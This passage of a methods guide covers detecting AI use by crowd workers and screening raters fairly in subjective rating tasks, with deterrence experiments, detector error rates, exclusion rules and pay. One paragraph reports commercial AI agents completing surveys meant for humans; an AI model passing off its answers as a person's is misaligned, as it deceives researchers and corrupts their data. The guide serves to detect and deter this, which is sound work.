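| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Signs of automated browsing | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for AI | 6% |
| Xu and Malkin | Repeated copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Text the person apparently hadn't typed | about 9% |
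| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries that a classifier judged AI-written | 33% to 35% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Any attempt to copy or paste on one page | 45% |

The last figure does not measure AI use, since people copy and paste for many reasons. The summaries are an extreme case, because a chatbot can easily write what people find tedious. Together, the estimates suggest that agents are rare on Prolific and that pasting in AI text is more common, especially in tasks with a lot of writing.

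None of these studies covered an ordinary rating job, in which people click through hundreds of similar items. Clicking an answer is quick, so raters may have less reason to consult a chatbot, unless the texts are long. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) plan to include data labelling in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial with about 4,000 people that will randomly vary pay, bonuses, technical barriers and penalties for using AI. They had reported no results when they last updated the trial's registration in May 2026.

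### Asking people not to use AI, and blocking paste

In the largest experiment on deterrence, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the summarising task. Each version paired one of three requests (none, a hint to use their own words, or a direct request not to use AI) with one of three barriers (none, showing the abstract as an image, or disabling copy and paste). An estimated 27.6% of workers used AI when there was no request or barrier, compared with 15.9% when there was a direct request and the abstract was an image. The hint had no clear effect.

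Workers who received the direct request wrote summaries that kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's important keywords, which the researchers used as a measure of quality. The researchers suggest that these workers may have become reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract.

Xu and Malkin tested similar measures in July and August 2025 on 250 people, in five groups of about 50. On Prolific, they suspected four of the 50 people who took the ordinary survey of using AI, and none of the 50 they had asked to promise not to use it. The difference could easily be due to chance. Doubling the survey's length to ten minutes did not increase suspected AI use.

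On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin flagged 83.7% of people in the ordinary version for apparent AI use. In a version with copy and paste disabled, at least 27.5% still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. People who would otherwise have pasted in an AI answer may have typed anything instead. Blocking paste also removes one of the clearest signs of AI use, so Xu and Malkin recommend allowing it and recording when it happens.

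Xu and Malkin also recommend asking people at the end whether they used AI, with a promise that the answer won't affect their pay. Nobody on Prolific admitted it, including the people they had flagged. But when they tested three commercial agents in February 2026, the agents disclosed the use of AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. An explicit request for human answers also made the agents much less likely to complete the survey. Later agents may behave differently, but both measures take almost no effort to add.

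### How researchers respond

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI use in their data. That figure doesn't show how many answers were AI-written, and people worried about the problem may have been more likely to take part. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

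Almost all of the 44 had expected the problem, and about 70% had taken precautions. Of those, 67.7% used warnings and 61.3% used attention checks, although attention checks are poor at catching AI. To recognise AI use, 63.6% of the 44 looked at writing style and the same share looked for unusually fast work. Only 11.4% used automatic detectors.

More than half of them excluded the suspect answers, 13.6% kept them without any special treatment, and 38.6% rejected the workers' submissions. Because the signals are so uncertain, some workers who wrote their own answers probably lost their pay because they wrote fluently.

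Whether AI help is acceptable depends on the task. Of 120 researchers who gave a view, 11.7% said AI help was never acceptable, while about half accepted it in some cases, such as correcting grammar or looking up facts. A requester who wants opinions could reasonably let raters use AI to polish their written reasons but forbid them to ask a chatbot for the rating.

### How often a flag is right

A tool that detects AI can exclude honest people, as any other filter can. In Prolific's test of detection methods, a set of visual illusions caught every agent but also flagged nearly one in three people. Zhang and colleagues discarded several tests after more than 16% of the people they watched in person failed each one. Without that comparison, a requester could have mistaken those failures for widespread AI use.

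Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* gives error rates for the company's own detection system. In Prolific's testing, it caught 78.9% of AI-assisted responses and had a false positive rate of 0.6%. When it flagged a response, it was right 98.7% of the time. That last figure depends on how many of the tested responses involved AI. If *p* is the share of responses that do:

share of flags that are right = 0.789*p* / (0.789*p* + 0.006 × (1 − *p*))

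For 1,000 responses, this gives:

| AI-assisted responses | Correctly flagged | Genuine responses flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| 100 (10%) | 79 | 5 | 94% |
| 300 (30%) | 237 | 4 | 98% |

Prolific estimates that fewer than 1% of its participants' responses involve AI help. If so, at least four in ten flags would be wrong.

The system may wrongly flag more than 0.6% of genuine responses. Prolific also reports an overall accuracy of 88.4%, but its other three figures imply about 92% if 0.6% is the share of genuine responses that were flagged. All four figures are consistent if 0.6% is instead the share of all tested responses that were genuine but flagged, and about half of the tested responses were AI-assisted. The system would then flag about 1.2% of genuine responses, and if 1% of responses were AI-assisted, only 40% of its flags would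 be correct. The figures may also come from separate tests, but Prolific's summary is unclear on this.

A flag is therefore a good reason to read a rater's other answers, but not to refuse payment automatically. The part of the system that detects AI help also works only on written answers, so a requester who wants to use it in a task made up entirely of clicks has to add at least one question that raters answer in their own words.

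## A screening plan for a subjective rating task, from pilot to report

The order of the steps matters because filters chosen after the requester has seen the ratings can determine the result. The requester first decides what the ratings are for, then pilots the task, fixes the exclusion rules, screens people at entry, monitors the work, reads the answers of anyone the filters flag, pays, and reports.

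### Deciding whose judgement to collect

The requester first has to decide whether raters should give their own views or apply a rule. In *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* (2024), Zhu and Rzeszotarski imagine researchers who want examples of good chatbot output and tell raters only that. The ratings come back inconsistent because the raters have to guess what the researchers mean by "good". Zhu and Rzeszotarski warn that requesters may respond to problems like this by looking for better workers when they should rewrite the task.

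A requester who wants raters' own opinions should say so clearly in the instructions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot answers, for which raters were told to go by their own preferences and disregard what the company might value.

Even then, the requester has to decide whether to ask raters for their own views or for their estimates of other people's. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe DIVE, a dataset on the safety of AI-generated images. Raters said how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 0.85 for themselves and 1.24 for others, and women averaged 1.08 and 1.33. The gap between men and women was more than twice as large when raters gave their own views. A requester who asks only how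 other people would react will miss much of the difference between groups.

The reasons raters write for their ratings in a pilot show whether they have understood the task. Raters asked for their own views who write that a post "breaks the guidelines" think they are enforcing a rule. The instructions also need work if raters asked to enforce a rule write that they disliked the tone.

### Piloting the task and fixing the rules

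The pilot should use the same platform and pay as the real task, and include people from every group whose views matter. It gives the requester a median time, a failure rate for each check and the share of raters who choose each answer. If people fail a check but write sensible reasons for their ratings, the check is probably flawed. An "unsure" option also helps. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters who chose it whether the image was unclear or they lacked the cultural context. Either problem would otherwise look like carelessness or dissent.

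The requester should then write down the exclusion rules before looking at any results. Otherwise, the requester is free to choose among filters that can give very different results. In *Filtering Survey Responses from Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Schmidt, Dost and Maier (2019) gave 198 Mechanical Turk workers a survey that included two well-known psychological effects, then applied seven kinds of filter to the same data. When they removed a third of the participants according to time per page, the effect size was 0.31, which is small by the usual conventions and the same as when they removed a third at random. When they removed the third who did worst on attention checks, it was 0.87, which is large.

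The effect size jumped as the filters became stricter, which suggests that a few people with extreme answers had a lot of influence in this small sample. The jump is a reason not to trust 0.87 too much, and it shows how easily a researcher could find a filter that gives the desired result.

A filter that produces a larger effect size may not keep more careful people. One filter removed people according to how much their reading speed varied between pages. At its strictest, it raised the effect size to 0.78, compared with 0.32 for random removal. But the people it kept had passed only 54% of the attention checks, compared with 73% for those left after random removal.

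Schmidt and colleagues suggest using a machine-learning model to combine all the signals, so that researchers can't pick the one they like. They admit that someone still has to decide how many people to remove.

For a task in which raters judge 30 chatbot replies, the rules might be:

- flag anyone who fails two of three plain attention checks
- flag anyone whose median time is below half the estimated time for reading and rating a reply
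- have someone read each flagged rater's other answers, and remove the rater only if those answers show no sign of reading
- report the results with and without the people removed.

A requester who later wants to change a threshold probably chose it badly or dislikes the result. Either way, the report should include the figures under the original rule.

### Screening at entry

Raters lose the least when they are screened at the start, because they haven't yet done much work. The raters for Community Alignment began with ten practice conversations, in which they chose among four chatbot answers at each turn and explained their choices. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the practice tasks. In one, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, but only one answer was an essay. The others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke.

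This kind of test suits a task about preferences because it doesn't ask which of several reasonable essays is best. But it is easy to pass: someone clicking at random has a one-in-four chance, and someone who only glances at each answer can get it right. Passing therefore doesn't show that a person will read two similar essays to the end.

The researchers removed anyone who failed at least two tests. But if each conversation counted as one task, ten conversations contained about one test on average, so most people could not have failed twice during training. If each turn counted as a task, ten conversations contained between two and four tests. A requester who copies this rule should make sure everyone gets enough tests for it to work.

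More unusually, the researchers also set a standard for whole groups. They divided raters into queues of 500 people from one country and language, and a queue could not start the real task until its members had passed at least 85% of its attention tests. When a whole queue falls short, confusing instructions are a more likely cause than hundreds of careless people. All raters received the instructions in English, even those who rated answers in Hindi or Italian, so a low score in one queue could have revealed a language problem.

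Entry conditions also affect whose views a requester collects. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues accepted people in the United States or the United Kingdom who spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed to see harmful content. The last condition is reasonable, but it may select people who are less easily upset by such images. A report should list these conditions along with the filters.

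### Checks that need no right answer

During the task, a requester can look for carelessness without deciding which answers are correct. The checks below are better for choosing whose work to read than for removing people automatically.

*Repeated items* appear twice, far enough apart that raters are unlikely to remember their first answer. Someone who answers "yes" to a share *q* of items without reading them will repeat an answer with probability

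*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

This is 50% for a person who chooses evenly at random between two options, 82% for one who chooses "yes" nine times out of ten, and 100% for one who always gives the same answer. Repeated items therefore catch random clicking but miss raters who give the same answer every time.

Repeated items also catch honest people who change their minds. If attentive raters repeat their answers 85% of the time, about 16% of them will change at least two out of five answers. The requester can use the pilot to choose better items to repeat. The best are those that each person answers the same way twice, even if different people give different answers.

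Repeated items seem to measure something different from attention checks. Schmidt and colleagues showed participants the same six statements at the start and end of the survey, and combined the results with other measures of consistency. Removing the third of participants who did worst on attention checks gave a score of 0.62, hardly better than the 0.59 from removing a third at random.

*Written reasons* show whether a rater noticed anything specific. Before a Community Alignment queue could start the real task, auditors had to rate at least 85% of a sample of its explanations as medium or high quality. The researchers later removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI. All the checks together removed more than 350 people, roughly one in ten, leaving 3,603 raters in the finished dataset. The description of the checks gives only this total,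 not how many people failed attention tests or wrote poor explanations.

The difference matters because someone who writes poorly may still read carefully. Everyone had to explain their choices in English so that the company managing the raters could check them. A careful reader of Portuguese who writes basic English could look lazy, and more so next to someone who pastes in a chatbot's explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the preferences they collected may not represent people in places where English isn't spoken.

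Auditors can also mistake an opinion they dislike for a bad explanation. They should ask whether the rater's reason refers to something in the item, rather than whether it convinces them. "Too long, and I only wanted the recipe" is a good reason even if the auditor preferred the longer answer.

*Runs of identical answers* are easy to count but are weak evidence of inattention when one answer is common. An attentive rater who finds 76% of 50 randomly ordered images harmless has a 56% chance of choosing "not harmful" at least ten times in a row. If the rater found half of the images harmless, the chance would be 2%. The limit on run length should therefore depend on how common each answer was in the pilot.

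In tasks that compare two replies, the requester can avoid this problem by randomizing which reply appears on the left. Someone who then chooses the left-hand reply 20 times in a row is almost certainly not expressing a preference, although someone who always chooses the shorter reply may well be expressing one.

### Reading the work of flagged raters

DIVE is a good example of combining several signals with human judgement. Each rater was supposed to see 50 AI-generated images with their prompts, plus five harmless images as attention checks. One check was an image made from the prompt "Photo of an Irish dog". Rastogi and colleagues first classed 20 raters as low quality because they had rated fewer than 45 images or answered fewer than four of the checks. The researchers then used five flags to decide whose work to inspect.

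| Signal | What triggered a flag | An attentive rater who might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Accuracy below 1, apparently meaning any mistake | Someone who chose "unsure" |
| Total time | Under 20 minutes | A fast reader |
| Comments | Fewer than two | Someone who saw little harm to explain |
| Inconsistent answers | No stated limit | Someone who misunderstood part of the form |
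| "Not harmful" answers | More than 35 | Someone who found most of the images harmless |

The last flag is sensible because "not at all harmful" was the right answer to all five checks. A person who clicked that option throughout would pass every check and also look consistent.

But the flag can easily catch raters who are giving their honest opinion. Before the study, people trained in safety policy judged the same 1,000 images, and the majority of them considered only 24% unsafe. A rater who agreed with that majority would find about 38 of 50 images safe, which is over the limit of 35. If the count includes the five checks, a careful rater would be flagged for finding only 31 of the 50 ordinary images harmless. "Safe" under a policy isn't quite the same as "not at all harmful", so some of these people would have chosen a slightly higher point on the scale, but a rater could still reasonably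 exceed the limit.

The flag probably also affects some groups more than others. The average score for harm to oneself was 0.77 among White raters and 1.2 among Black raters, and raters who give lower scores are more likely to exceed the limit. Automatically removing flagged raters would have made the images look more harmful and changed the comparison between groups, which was the purpose of the study.

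The signals aren't independent, either. Comments were mostly optional, and a person who finds an image harmless has little to comment on and may finish sooner. Such a rater could therefore trigger three of the flags, and a reviewer who counts them as separate pieces of evidence will be too confident that the rater was careless.

Rastogi and colleagues reduced these risks by reading the flagged work before deciding whether to keep it. They looked at whether a failed check had a good explanation, such as a comment or an "unsure" answer, and whether the reasons given for harm made sense. Among people who finished quickly, they looked for many answers in under 10 to 15 seconds with occasional long pauses, which could mean the person had rushed and then waited. They could keep a person's data if the comments were thoughtful.

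The last flag would have been less necessary if the five checks had had different right answers. For example, one could have been an instruction to choose "completely harmful", which wouldn't have required showing raters another distressing image.

Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, or between 690 and 750 in total. The main results include 637 of them, so the study seems to have excluded between 53 and 113 people. It is hard to say how many of those were careless. A requester can get some idea by having two people review the same flagged raters without seeing each other's decisions or the effect on the results. The criteria for review are too vague if the reviewers often disagree, and the flags are too strict if they clear nearly everyone.

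### Excluding data without withholding pay

Leaving someone's ratings out of the analysis and refusing to pay them are separate decisions. Doubt about the data is enough reason to leave the ratings out, but refusing payment takes money from a person who may have done the work. Prolific advises requesters to pay people who have clearly made some effort, even if their data are too poor to use.

Failing fair attention checks is one of the grounds on which Prolific lets requesters refuse payment. Others are skipping compulsory questions and writing gibberish where the task called for a paragraph. Speed counts only if a person's total time is at least three standard deviations below the average, and time on a single page never counts. In DIVE, the average was 37 minutes and the standard deviation 21, so the limit would have been

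37 − (3 × 21) = −26 minutes

Nobody could have lost their pay for working too fast under this rule, although the researchers treated finishing in under 20 minutes as a reason to inspect a person's work. They paid $22.50 for completing the study, about $36 an hour at the average completion time.

Prolific also limits how many submissions a requester can reject in each study. A requester who reaches the limit should check the task for faults before asking for an increase. If a technical problem stops people from finishing, Prolific suggests asking them to withdraw and considering partial payment.

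Before it closed, Mechanical Turk gave requesters similar advice. Its *Approving and rejecting work* said that they should reject only work that clearly showed no effort, and that it was wrong to penalise people for unclear instructions or honest misunderstandings. Workers had little protection when requesters ignored this. *Taking A HIT* (2016) analysed 437 comments by workers and identified rejection as a major risk. Workers blamed badly designed tasks and technical errors as well as dishonest requesters, and protected themselves by avoiding new requesters and choosing safer tasks. Unfair rejections can therefore harm the data too, because careful workers with a good record to protect may stay away.

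The law is starting to address automatic decisions about workers. The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through digital platforms the right to have a person review significant decisions and to contest them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but a day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so (*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Whatever the law requires, a requester who refuses payment should tell the rater why and have a person consider any objection.

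### Reporting the result at each stage

The following figures are invented. A requester asks 200 people to judge whether each of 30 chatbot replies is helpful, and shows three of the replies twice to measure consistency. Twelve people fail two of three attention checks and ten are too fast. Six are in both groups, so the rules flag 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 people.

A reviewer then reads their written reasons. Three people flagged only for speed mention specific details from the replies, and one who failed two checks had reported that the instructions didn't load properly. The reviewer clears these four and removes the other twelve.

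The requester also tries an opinion-based test, using replies they have already judged helpful or unhelpful. The test removes another fifty people.

| | Raters | Under 30 | Same answer to a repeated reply | Replies judged "helpful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 60 (30%) | 85% | 61% |
| After effort checks and review | 188 | 56 (30%) | 87% | 62% |
| After the opinion-based test | 138 | 26 (19%) | 87% | 71% |

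If the requester reported only the last row and wrote that "quality control removed 62 low-quality raters", readers would probably trust the 71%. They could not know that nine of the ten points came from the opinion-based test.

With all three rows, readers can work out how the removed people answered. Counting only first ratings, the 188 people who passed the effort checks and review gave 5,640 ratings, and the 138 who also passed the opinion-based test gave 4,140. The fifty people in between therefore judged

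(0.62 × 5,640 − 0.71 × 4,140) / 1,500 ≈ 37%

of the replies helpful, about half the rate of the people who stayed. The other columns suggest that they weren't simply careless. Consistency rose when the requester removed the twelve people who seemed not to be reading, but stayed the same when the fifty left. Thirty of the fifty were under 30, so the test cut that group's share from 30% to 19%. The likeliest explanation is that younger raters had a different idea of a helpful reply.

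Consistency alone doesn't show that the fifty raters were reading, since people who always clicked "not helpful" would also be perfectly consistent. The requester should check how much each person's answers varied and read a sample of their reasons. If the fifty often wrote that a reply was too long or didn't answer the question, they were reading.

The main result should be 62%, because it follows from rules that the requester fixed in advance and that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the replies. The 61% shows that removing the twelve hardly mattered. The 71% is worth reporting if it is described as the view of people who share the requester's standards.

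On Prolific, the requester could refuse to pay the eleven people removed for failing two checks, but probably not the one removed only for being fast. If each person earns $6, paying all twelve costs $72 of the $1,200 total. The requester must still pay the fifty people who failed the opinion-based test, because disagreeing with the requester isn't a valid reason for rejection.

The report should also give the wording of the checks, how many people each rule flagged and how many of them the reviewer cleared. If privacy allows, the requester can publish the removed ratings, labelled as such. Rastogi and colleagues did this for DIVE, keeping the low-quality raters in the dataset but out of the main results, so other researchers can apply different rules and see what changes.
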